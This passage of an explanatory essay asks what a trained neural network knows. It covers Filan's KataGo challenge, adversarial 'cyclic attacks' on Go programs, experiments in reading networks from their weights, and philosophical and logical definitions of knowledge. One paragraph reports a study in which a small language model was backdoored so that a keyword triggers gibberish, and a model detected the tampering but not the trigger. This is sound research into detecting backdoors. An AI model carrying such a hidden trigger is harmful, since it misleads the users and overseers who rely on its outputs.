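# The missing definition of knowledge and the use of explanation requests to study neural networks

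## The question of what a trained network knows

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by a training process rather than a programmer. People who work with neural networks commonly say that they know things, for example that a language model knows the capital of Mozambique or that a Go program knows a group of stones is lost. But nobody has a definition of knowledge that would let someone examine a network and list what it knows. Without one, researchers have mostly asked for explanations of what a network does and checked whether those explanations are right.

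The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan (2021), in *Challenge*, gave the problem a concrete form. He asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. (Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and compete to surround territory.)

### The Go challenge

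Filan required the contestant to know "literally everything" the program knows about the game. The program also has to be the best one the contestant can get at the time, or so close in strength that ratings cannot separate the two. Understanding last year's best program does not count, although Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that was the best on or after the day he posted. Contestants who find the existing programs too opaque may build their own, as long as it is the strongest.

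KataGo was the best public Go program in 2021 and is still the standard example. As *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes it, KataGo has a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure then uses the move probabilities to choose which continuations to explore and the win estimates to evaluate the positions they reach. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, with the network trained to predict the moves that the search settles on and the winner of each game. This makes "what KataGo knows" hard to define, because some of that knowledge may be in the network and some may appear only once the search has run. Filan wanted this difficulty, and chose a Go program partly because it plans, whereas a network that recognises images mostly detects visual patterns.

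The demand for the current best program has proved hard to meet because KataGo keeps changing. Its developers replaced its tree search with a new search algorithm in 2022, introduced a new network design in 2023 and a larger network in 2024, and in July 2026 released their first transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The public training run has produced 958 networks since November 2020. An account of KataGo that relied on the structure of the 2021 network would have gone out of date several times over.

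A contestant also cannot claim to be the better player. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he played with a two-stone handicap and would not say with confidence that he could do it again. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that he told reporters before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

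Filan's challenge was demanding. Anyone who met it could write a new program that plays just like the old one without copying its numbers. They could also predict how the old program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without testing that strategy against it. Filan's example was mimic Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board.

The corollary about unfamiliar strategies has since had something like a real test. Researchers trained opponents to beat KataGo, and the opponents found a "cyclic attack" in which they lure the program into forming a large ring of stones that it then fails to defend. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same attack works on other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, and on a program the researchers built with a quite different network design. Someone who knew everything KataGo had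 right and wrong about surrounded groups would have predicted the attack, but the researchers had to find it through play.

Filan wrote that one attraction of his challenge was that "you need to actually understand what it means for models to know something". He did not explain what it means himself, and much of the long discussion under the post was about whether the word "know" was clear enough for the challenge to depend on it.

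### Weights and activations

The difficulty is easier to see with the machinery in view. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number of its own, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f might be the rule "if the total is negative, output zero; otherwise leave it alone". Take a unit with inputs 1 and 3, w-values 2 and −1, and b equal to zero. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. Change the −1 to 0.5 and it outputs 3.5.

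The w's and b's are the network's **weights**, which are set during training. A computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights then stay fixed, and researchers call the finished network a **model**. The a's are its **activations**, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. KataGo uses the same weights for every position, but its activations change from position to position.

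A language model works the same way, with text in place of stones. It takes in a passage converted into numbers and outputs a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. After "The capital of Mozambique is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Maputo".

*Understanding understanding* (2020) represents a network as y = N(x, W), a function that turns an input x into an output y using its weights W. Anyone with the model file has far more access to this function than neuroscientists have to a brain. They can write it out in full and read every weight. They can also stop the computation halfway, change one number and run it again, as often as they like.

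### Having the numbers without understanding them

In one sense, then, Filan's challenge is trivial, because anyone who downloads KataGo has everything it knows. Jaime Ruiz's blog post *Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks* (2019) explains what is wrong with that answer by comparing a network to a picture. A photograph can be written as a list of pixel values, with three numbers for the colour of each dot, so a photograph of a thousand dots by a thousand becomes three million numbers. The list contains everything in the photograph, but you could read it for a week without learning whether the photograph shows a dog.

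A screen can turn a photograph's list of numbers back into an image that people can see. Nobody has a comparable way to make weights in general understandable. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers understand the short program that trains a Go network and have a complete description of the trained network, yet cannot say how it chooses one move over another.

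Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the difficulty comes from Go as much as from neural networks. Three rules, applied in order of importance, are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe. No such short list is known for Go, and they think that however many rules you wrote down, the ones you left out would still contain plenty of information about how to play better. If that is right, and if understanding requires a compact description, as they believe it has so far, then no person will ever understand everything KataGo knows at once. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that a network's workings may one day prove intelligible. Even if the conjecture is correct, a person might still be able to find out any particular thing about the program when they needed it.

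A recent experiment comes closer to testing directly whether a network can be understood from its numbers. For *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues trained small networks to play three simple video games. They gave the raw weights, about 17,000 numbers, to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which could not run the networks or use any tools. Astra was very good at working out where things were on the board. One network played Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that pop up from nine holes, and in all three attempts Astra found the nine holes and named the game. It mostly missed how the games worked. In this version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by standing on it and pressing nothing, but Astra concluded that the player avoids that action. In another game, it never worked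 out that the enemy ship was firing the objects the player had to dodge.

The layout was the easy part for people too. Colouring each square of the board by the size of the weights attached to it produces a heatmap in which the holes are easy to see. This works for the first layer of a small network, and it shows where things are but not what the network does about them. The team ran only a few attempts per game during a three-day sprint, so the exact scores are weak evidence, but the same gap appeared when they changed the task. They gave Astra two small language models, one of which they had corrupted during training so that a certain keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra picked out the corrupted model in all ten runs but never identified the keyword.

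Astra can also write a network's weights itself, number by number, and it wrote a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. Only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights differ from zero. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate the weights back into ordinary code without running the network, and both produced programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The weights were readable, despite their number, because Astra had set them to carry out a plan. The networks that people most want to understand are trained, and training does not set weights according to such a plan.

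### Three questions about Maputo

In the earlier example of the language model that answers "Maputo", the question "What does the model know?" combines three questions that need different kinds of answer.

A correct answer does not settle whether a model knows that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique. The model may only have linked "capital" and "Mozambique" to "Maputo", so that it fails when asked which country Maputo is the capital of. Whether that would still be knowledge depends on the definition, and philosophers have offered several. Ruiz shows that even simple cases quickly become unclear. If a program learns to play Minetest, a computer game about digging and building, when does it learn that a pickaxe is a tool? The game's code could settle what this question means, because it can define what a tool is and list the pickaxe as one, but there is no such code for facts about Mozambique.

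Filan's challenge concerns the larger question of what the model knows in total. Checking facts one at a time cannot answer it unless the inspector already has a list of facts to check, and a Go program may well rely on patterns that players have no word for. It is also unclear how to count pieces of knowledge, since "Maputo is the capital of Mozambique" and "Mozambique is governed from Maputo" could be one piece or two.

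The third question is **how an outsider could find out** what a network knows. It can be answered before the other two, just as a teacher can find out whether a pupil knows a capital city without having a theory of knowledge. The obvious method is to test behaviour, but tests can miss cases. In Minetest, tools do not stack in a player's inventory, so a program that never tries to stack iron pickaxes seems to have grasped something about tools, but Ruiz notes that it might try to stack bronze ones if it ever found any. Researchers can also look inside the model, for instance by training a small classifier to read a fact from its activations.

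### Asking why and how

Much of the work on finding out what a trained network knows relies on **explanation requests**. An explanation request is a why or how question, asked of a model or about one, whose answer someone then judges for correctness. "How did the model arrive at Maputo?" is an explanation request, whereas "What is the capital of Mozambique?" is not.

Explanation requests serve as a **proxy** for knowledge, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. An exam mark is a useful proxy for what a student has learned, but it misleads when the student has crammed the likely questions.

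In Shin's first game against KataGo, KataGo's second move was three spaces from Shin's stone in the upper right corner, where human players would usually approach the stone differently or extend along the side. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but Son reports that it also made a month of his preparation useless. KataGo may have played there because such moves had done well in the handicap games it played against itself, or because several moves had almost equal estimates and this one came out slightly ahead. Only the first explanation would be grounds for saying that KataGo knew something about handicap Go. KataGo's output does not show which explanation is correct, since it contains probabilities and estimates but no reasons.

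The answer to an explanation request can come from four sources. The model itself can answer if it produces language, as the model that says "Maputo" does. KataGo does not produce language, so someone or something else has to answer for it. A **reporter** is a component that researchers train to answer questions using another model's internal state. An analysing algorithm takes in a model's weights or activations and returns a description of them, such as the heatmaps of the game networks. A human researcher can also study the model's internals and write the explanation.

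Some Go programs can now explain their moves in words. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) examines a version of LoGos, a language model that recommends moves and gives its analysis in text. Earlier work on such models had found that a suitable move can come with an inaccurate explanation and misused Go terms. When that happens, anyone judging what the model knows has to decide whether the move or the explanation is better evidence.

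## Philosophical definitions of knowledge applied to neural networks

A definition of knowledge might help with cases like the Go model that makes a good move but explains it badly. Philosophers have proposed many definitions, nearly all with people in mind. Most start from the **justified true belief** definition, which says that a person knows a statement if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, few philosophers now accept this definition as it stands, although most think that knowledge requires all three conditions.

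### Truth, belief and justification

Truth causes no trouble in the case of the model that answers "Maputo", because Maputo is the capital of Mozambique whatever the model does.

The belief condition is harder to apply. The definition requires outright belief, which is closer to being sure of something than to thinking it likely. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford tested this condition with the example of Albert, who takes a history quiz and thinks he is guessing when he correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert also gets most of the other questions right, so he must have learned the dates and retained them. Radford thought that Albert knew the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he doesn't know it. A language model that gives "Maputo" a probability of 40 per cent, with the rest spread thinly over other cities, is in much the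 same position as Albert.

Researchers can set a threshold or use another rule that philosophers have proposed for assigning beliefs to a system. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's belief as a probability and examines how it changes when the prompt contains evidence. Models were confident and accurate when given true, relevant evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, although it should not change a belief, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. If a paragraph about the weather can lower a model's confidence in the answer "Maputo", the probability it gives in response to one prompt is a poor measure of what it believes.

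The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists think that justification depends only on things internal to the believer, such as the evidence they have. Externalists also count outside factors, such as whether the belief came from a process that usually produces true ones. An externalist can therefore accept the model's training as its justification, provided that training mostly produces right answers. An internalist has fewer grounds for calling the model justified, because it retains only its weights, not the sentences about Maputo that shaped them. But most people cannot remember where they learned their capital cities either, so an internalist who rejects the model's justification for this reason must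 also reject theirs.

### Gettier's counterexample

The American philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can meet all three conditions and still fall short of knowledge. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job:

1. The president of the company assures Smith that Jones will get the job, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
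2. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
3. In fact Smith himself will get the job, though he has no idea of this.
4. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because he knows nothing about the coins that make it true. The argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that the justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Such cases are much older than Gettier's paper. Around the year 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and finds water there under a rock.

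A similar case could arise with a language model. Beira is a port in Mozambique, whose capital is Maputo. Suppose that a normally accurate atlas in the training text mistakenly places Beira in Eswatini, and that a second misprint gives Maputo as Eswatini's capital. Asked for the capital of the country that contains Beira, a model trained on the atlas might identify the country as Eswatini and answer "Maputo". The answer comes from a good source, but it is correct only because the two errors cancelled out.

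*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) finds the same fault in the design of AI agents, programs in which a language model works with tools such as search engines. An agent may treat a statement as an observation because a tool returned it, even if a model generated it. For example, an agent might look up a country's capital with a tool that is itself a language model and record the reply as a fact. The reply may be true, but nothing connects the agent's reason for accepting it with what makes it true.

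### The main repairs

Most replies to Gettier either add a fourth condition or replace justification with something else. The simplest addition is that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This excludes Smith and the model with the faulty atlas. But some lucky beliefs involve no inference. A man sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is right only because a real dog is hidden a few feet away. To apply the condition to a language model, someone must also establish whether the model inferred its answer at all. If "Mozambique" leads straight to "Maputo", there is no premise that could be false, so any memorised answer meets the condition.

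Robert Nozick proposed **sensitivity** as a condition, which requires that the person would not believe the statement if it were false. The traveller fails this test, since the mirage would have fooled him even if there had been no water under the rock. Saul Kripke objected using a well-known example in which Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Suppose the fakes are always green and real barns always red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is then sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn may not be, and it would be odd if he knew the first but not the second.

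Whether the Maputo model meets the sensitivity condition depends on how one imagines the statement being false. If Mozambique had moved its capital to Beira in 1990, the training text would have reflected the move and the model would presumably answer "Beira". If the move had happened last week, the model's weights would be the same and it would still answer "Maputo". The condition applies to whichever situation is closer to the real one, and there is no agreed way to measure closeness.

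Ernest Sosa reversed the condition. A belief is **safe** if it is true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. In Juan Comesaña's counterexample, Judy gives all the guests of a Halloween party the same correct directions, but the hosts will move the party if she sees a man called Michael. One guest very nearly came dressed as Michael. He seems to know where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false.

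For facts as stable as capital cities, the safety condition is also too easy to satisfy. Mozambique is not about to change its capital, so any belief that Maputo is the capital is safe, even one attributed to a program that prints "Maputo" in reply to every question. An alternative test is whether the method behind the answer also gives true answers to nearby questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is. The program would fail this test, but someone would have to decide which questions count as nearby.

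Reliabilists drop justification and require that a reliable process produced the belief. Fred Dretske liked this approach because he wanted a definition that allowed frogs and dogs to know things, and it is strange to think of a frog as having justified beliefs. The approach suits neural networks for the same reason. Henry is a problem for it, since eyesight is reliable and yet he seems not to know that he is looking at a barn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the "generality problem" among the objections to reliabilism. Every belief comes from many processes, some broad and some narrow, and they can differ in reliability. A model might be right about 99 per cent of capitals, 80 per cent of facts about Africa and 60 per cent of questions in Welsh. A question in Welsh about the capital of Mozambique falls under all three. Researchers can measure each figure, but reliabilism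 does not specify which one to use.

Alvin Goldman's early theory required a causal connection between the fact and the belief. In the simplest case, the fact causes the belief. The Maputo model meets this requirement, because Mozambique's government sits in Maputo, people write about it, and training on what they write sets the model's weights. Henry meets it too, because the real barn causes his belief, so the barn example counts against this theory as well. With a language model, the cause is hard to trace. If the answer came mainly from a novel whose author had invented the detail, the fact would have played no part in it, but the answer would look the same.

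Sosa later compared believing to archery. An archer may shoot skilfully but hit the target only because one gust of wind blew the arrow off course and another blew it back, in which case the skill does not explain the hit. On this **virtue** theory, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill. Smith therefore lacks knowledge, because his reasoning was fine but his belief was true because of the coins in his own pocket. Henry is a harder case because he does seem to recognise the barn by skill, and Sosa accepts that he knows.

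The virtue theory gives the clearest account of what it would mean for a language model to succeed by luck. Asked for the capital of Mozambique, one model might answer "Maputo" because it can recall capitals, and another because it names whichever city its training text mentioned most often alongside the country. Asked about Australia, the first answers "Canberra" and the second probably answers "Sydney". The second model's success with Maputo was therefore luck in Sosa's sense. To apply the theory in general, though, researchers would need to know how a model arrives at each answer, which is often what they are trying to find out.

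### Zagzebski's recipe and knowledge without parts

*The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) argues that no definition of knowledge as "true belief plus something else" can work unless the something else guarantees truth. To construct a counterexample to any other definition of this form, Zagzebski starts with a belief that has the extra ingredient but happens to be false, then changes the story so that the belief turns out true for an unrelated reason.

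In one of Zagzebski's examples, a doctor has excellent evidence that a patient has virus X. The symptoms fit no other known virus, and the patient's antibody levels are very high. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, so the doctor's belief is justified but false. Zagzebski then adds that the patient caught virus X a few days ago, too recently for it to have affected the symptoms or the antibodies. The doctor's belief is now true, and she has relied on nothing false, but she still doesn't know that the patient has virus X.

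The recipe works on the Maputo model too. If Mozambique moved its capital to Beira after the model's training ended, the model's belief would become false, although the sources and process that produced it would be unchanged. If a new government then moved the capital back a week before someone asked, the answer "Maputo" would be correct again without any change in the model.

Zagzebski saw three responses to Gettier cases, each with a drawback. The first is to require justification that guarantees truth, but training doesn't guarantee truth, so a model would know nothing on this view, and people would know much less than they think. The second is to loosen the connection between justification and truth until luck no longer matters, and accept that Smith knows about the coins. The third is to add a condition about luck to the definition, but some luck is harmless. A person who wins an encyclopedia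 in a raffle and reads it gains knowledge from it, and a model whose training text happened to include a good atlas is lucky in the same way. The condition would have to separate harmless luck from the kind that prevents knowledge, without using the idea of knowledge.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that philosophers were mistaken to try to analyze knowledge into simpler ingredients, because knowledge is more basic than those ingredients. Few concepts break down into simpler ones, and nobody expects such an analysis of "animal". Williamson uses knowledge to explain other things, such as evidence, which he takes to be whatever a person knows. He still thinks that knowledge has necessary conditions, including safety, but he warns that one may have to decide whether a person knows something before one can tell whether their belief is safe, so the safety condition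 is little help to someone inspecting a neural network. Williamson also calls knowledge a mental state, so anyone who applies his view to the Maputo model first has to decide whether the model has mental states.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds no consensus that any of the repairs has succeeded. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint has criticised the use of this literature as a starting point for finding knowledge in machines.

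### Five definitions rewritten for language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, truly knows that the Earth is round, and restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that each could apply to a model. The least demanding, from Crispin Sartwell, equates knowledge with true belief but requires the belief to fit with the model's other beliefs. The second is justified true belief, and the third is Williamson's view that knowledge is basic. The fourth is Zagzebski's virtue theory, under which the model must reach the answer in an intellectually sound way. The last is a pragmatic definition drawn from J. L. Austin, which concerns how well the supposed knowledge works in practice.

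Whether the Maputo model knows the capital of Mozambique would depend on the definition. Suppose it correctly names Maputo but, when asked which country Maputo is the capital of, says "Malawi". It would fail Sartwell's test because the two answers are inconsistent. It might pass the pragmatic test if its users only ask for capitals.

Fierro and colleagues found that language model researchers are inconsistent about which of these definitions of knowledge they mean. Researchers often credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Mozambique is ___". This test falls short even of Sartwell's definition, because a model can fill the gap correctly and then contradict itself when someone rewords the question. Fierro and colleagues propose tests that match the definitions more closely.

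The team also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really know things. The survey can show whether the two professions mean the same thing by "knowledge". It is weaker evidence about whether models know anything, because each respondent's answer depends on which definition they had in mind.

### Know-how and tacit knowledge

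All of these definitions are about knowing that a statement is true, but a Go program's skill may be something else. In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, or **know-how**. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) retells one of his examples, a witty man who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot give anyone the recipe. Another of Ryle's examples is a boy learning chess. At first he recites the rules to himself, but later he follows them without thinking and may even lose the ability to state them. You can find out whether he knows how to play by having a game with him.

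By that test KataGo knows how to play Go. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* argues that neural networks have know-how but lack "knowledge with a rationale", meaning knowledge backed by a theory of why something holds and where it stops holding. In an example it borrows from Leibniz, people in the ancient world had always seen day follow night every twenty-four hours and assumed this was true everywhere, but it fails near the poles. Astronomy explains both the rule and the exception. KataGo's handling of surrounded groups resembles the ancient rule, since it held up in a huge number of games until researchers trained opponents to build large rings.

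Ability may not be enough for know-how. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of logics of knowledge, points out that people can digest food but would hardly claim to know how. Present ability may not be necessary either, because a chef in an empty kitchen still knows how to cook. The survey handles the chef's case by making know-how conditional, so that a person knows how to achieve a result given certain circumstances. On this account, the Go program KataGo knows how to beat a strong human given an opponent who does not try to build a ring of stones, a condition nobody would have thought to include before the attack.

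Philosophers still dispute whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. Intellectualists say that it reduces to knowing facts. On the version that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended in 2001, you know how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding one and you know that it is a way to ride one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out why Ryle had argued that a view like this leads to an endless regress. If acting intelligently meant first contemplating a fact about how to act, one could also do the contemplating intelligently or stupidly. Doing it intelligently would require an earlier act of contemplation, and so on forever. Intellectualists can reply that people often use facts without contemplating them first.

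The dispute matters for Filan's challenge to know everything the best Go program knows. If intellectualists are right, KataGo's skill might consist of knowing a huge number of facts about which moves work in which positions, and a contestant could in principle learn them. If Ryle is right, a contestant could learn every fact about KataGo's play and still lack its skill. Some writers deny that such programs have even know-how. A 2016 piece in the London Review of Books denied that DQN, a DeepMind program that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, knows how to repel an invasion.

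**Tacit knowledge**, a third candidate, is information that guides what someone does even if they cannot state it, as grammar guides people who have never studied it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies required that when several outputs depend on the same piece of information, a common internal cause must produce them, so correct output alone is not enough.

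The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrates the requirement with a language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words. Both understand the same sentences, but only the second has tacit knowledge of what the words mean. If the second speaker forgets one name, he stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

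Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, whereas Budding thinks that the design of language models allows them to. Researchers could test this on the Maputo model by altering the part that seems to produce "Maputo" and then asking for both the capital of Mozambique and the city where its government sits. If both answers change together, they probably depend on a single piece of stored information. If only one changes, the model may produce them through separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Few of the other definitions lead so directly to an experiment on a network's internals, although this one leaves open whether the stored information is justified.

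### Whether to say that models know things

In a 2024 article, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim propose a concept of knowledge designed for language models. They call it "instrumental knowledge", and a model gains it by learning to produce the right next word in various tasks. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" that people have, which draws on an internal picture of things and how they affect one another. A model may come to represent some of the real structure behind a task in order to do it well, and it would then have some worldly knowledge too. The Maputo model has instrumental knowledge because it completes the sentence correctly. How much worldly knowledge it has depends on whether anything inside it represents a country, a city and a government located in that city.

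*LLMs don't know anything*, a published reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, rejects the proposal. They class language models with maps and abacuses, as tools whose makers and users have the knowledge. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not good at arithmetic. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which normally refers to what people and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions. In their view, prediction can never amount to that. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall, for example, may learn that green follows red without ever realising that there is a traffic light outside.

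The argument about prediction is weaker against KataGo, which learned by playing moves and finding out which side won, and against language models that developers have trained further by rewarding successful actions. The argument about tools does not depend on how a system learned, but something can be useful to someone else and still have knowledge. A guide dog, for example, works for its owner and knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog has purposes of its own. The disagreement would then be about whether a model is an agent.

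More recent work mostly looks for a position in between. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs but judges their output as if it were a claim to knowledge. A model has some basis for naming the capital of France, but not for telling a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday when it has no access to the tracking data. We can object to the second claim without a theory of machine belief. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, consider whether models have justified true belief and, if not, whether some other form of knowledge would suit them.

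People can also use the word "know" well without defining it, and most who use it have never heard of Gettier. Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* notes that "know" is among the ten most common English verbs and that every human language is supposed to have an equivalent. Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that the word serves to identify people whose information others can trust. There may also be a looser sense that requires only true belief. A teacher who wants to know how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts the ones who answer "Vienna", without asking about their justification. In that sense, and probably in Craig's, a model that dependably answers "Maputo" knows the capital of Mozambique.

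This is a good reply to anyone who thinks researchers must stop using the word "knowledge" until philosophers agree on a definition. It works less well for models than for people, because a person who answers a question correctly usually has related abilities. A teacher can safely assume that a pupil who names Maputo as the capital of Mozambique could also say which country has Maputo as its capital, but researchers have to test whether a model can.

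## Knowledge in formal logic and the assumption of unlimited reasoning

The standard logic of knowledge defines knowledge so that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. This assumes far more about a knower than the teacher does about the pupil. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this epistemic logic in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, and computer scientists and economists later adopted it. The logic applies to machines as easily as to people because its definition of knowledge does not require belief or justification.

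### Hintikka's definition

Hintikka treated information as something that rules out possibilities. An agent (a person or a machine) knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear a yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would cluck constantly, but a dog would never bark. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out every situation without a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. But her information leaves open both a yard with a dog and one without, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

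In symbols, Kp means that the agent knows p, w ⊨ p means that p is true in situation w, and wRw′ means that the agent's information in w leaves w′ open. The definition is then

w ⊨ Kp if and only if w′ ⊨ p for every w′ such that wRw′

Logicians argue mostly about four principles, whose names are historical:

- **K:** K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). An agent that knows that p implies q, and knows p, also knows q.
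- **T:** Kp → p. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- **4:** Kp → KKp. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- **5:** ¬Kp → K¬Kp. An agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it.

K follows from the definition, whichever situations the agent's information leaves open. T holds as long as the agent never rules out its actual situation, and almost everyone accepts T. Hintikka also accepted 4, although Timothy Williamson has argued that 4 fails for knowledge gained from slightly inexact observation.

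Hintikka rejected axiom 5, but many computer scientists adopt it for idealised agents. The axiom doesn't suit agents that make mistakes. Suppose a language model believes that it knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The claim is false, so the model doesn't know it, and by axiom 5 the model knows that it doesn't know it. If knowing something involves believing it, the model believes both that it knows the claim and that it doesn't. An agent with consistent beliefs that obeyed axiom 5 could therefore never be wrong about having knowledge.

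### Logical omniscience

The more serious trouble comes from K, or rather from the definition behind it:

1. Suppose an agent knows p. Then p is true in every situation that its information leaves open.
2. Suppose also that q follows logically from p. Then there is no possible situation in which p is true and q is false.
3. So q is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open.
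4. By the definition, the agent knows q.

The argument works no matter how long the proof of q from p is. It also works without p, because truths of logic hold in every possible situation, so every agent knows all of them. Philosophers call this **logical omniscience**.

Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, gives the example of students who have just learned the axioms of set theory. Under the definition, they would already believe a difficult theorem, that every set can be well-ordered. Haas also imagines someone who knows only that Mary's phone number is six times thirty-one squared. That is 5766 in every situation, so the theory implies that this person knows her number, although they would have to do the multiplication before they could dial it. According to Haas, the problem is that the theory describes beliefs but leaves out the reasoning that produces them,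 and so treats all reasoning as if it took no time.

Go is another, larger example. If the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, every game must end, and the extra half-point that White usually receives rules out draws. In principle, one could list every possible game, mark who wins each, and work backwards to the empty board to find who wins under perfect play. At each position, the player to move can force a win if at least one move leaves the opponent unable to force one. The answer follows from the rules alone, so by Hintikka's definition anyone who has learned the rules knows who wins.

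No Go player or program knows which colour wins from every position. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². KataGo gives a probability of winning from the empty board, whereas the true answer is that one colour wins. A definition that counts every consequence of the rules as known would also make Filan's challenge easy, because a contestant who spent an afternoon learning the rules would then know everything KataGo knows about which positions are won, and much more.

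Hintikka acknowledged this problem in 1962, writing that a person may fail to see that p entails q, especially if the statements are complicated. One way to save the definition is to say that K describes what is implicit in an agent's information, whether or not the agent can work it out. Halpern, Moses and Vardi note in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that people who design networks of communicating computers can usefully describe what each computer "knows" in this sense, because the designers do the reasoning. But an agent can act only on what it has worked out for itself.

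### Repairs and what they give up

In the 1970s Hintikka proposed that an agent's information can fail to rule out situations that are in fact impossible. For example, a Go player may be unable to rule out either a situation in which Black wins under perfect play or one in which White does. One of these contradicts the rules, but the player cannot tell which, and so does not know who wins.

This blocks omniscience by letting logic fail in some of the situations. But if logic can fail in any way, an agent might know "p and q" without knowing p. The logician therefore has to let the agent miss hard consequences but not easy ones, and the definition does not specify how to separate the two. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses fail. A third response, from Max Cresswell, works only if it is changed into a theory of knowledge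 as a relation to sentences, a kind of theory that defenders of possible situations have often criticised.

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept Hintikka's K for implicit knowledge and added a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows p if it implicitly knows p and is aware of p. This works well for students who have never heard of well-ordering, but less well for Go, because players are aware of the question of who wins under perfect play. A logician can still get the right result by leaving the answer out of the player's awareness set, since the set may contain any sentences. But the set then no longer represents what the player is aware of, and it doesn't explain why the player doesn't know the answer.

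Halpern and colleagues replace the set with a procedure. They divide an agent's state into an algorithm A and some data d. Given a sentence and the data, the algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know the sentence, which is different from the sentence being false, and "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows. Writing Xp for **algorithmic knowledge** of p, the definition is

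Xp if and only if A(p, d) = "Yes"

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. Otherwise knowledge would be too easy to attain, because for any sentence, either a trivial program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" gives the right answer. An agent that could run both would still need to know which to use.

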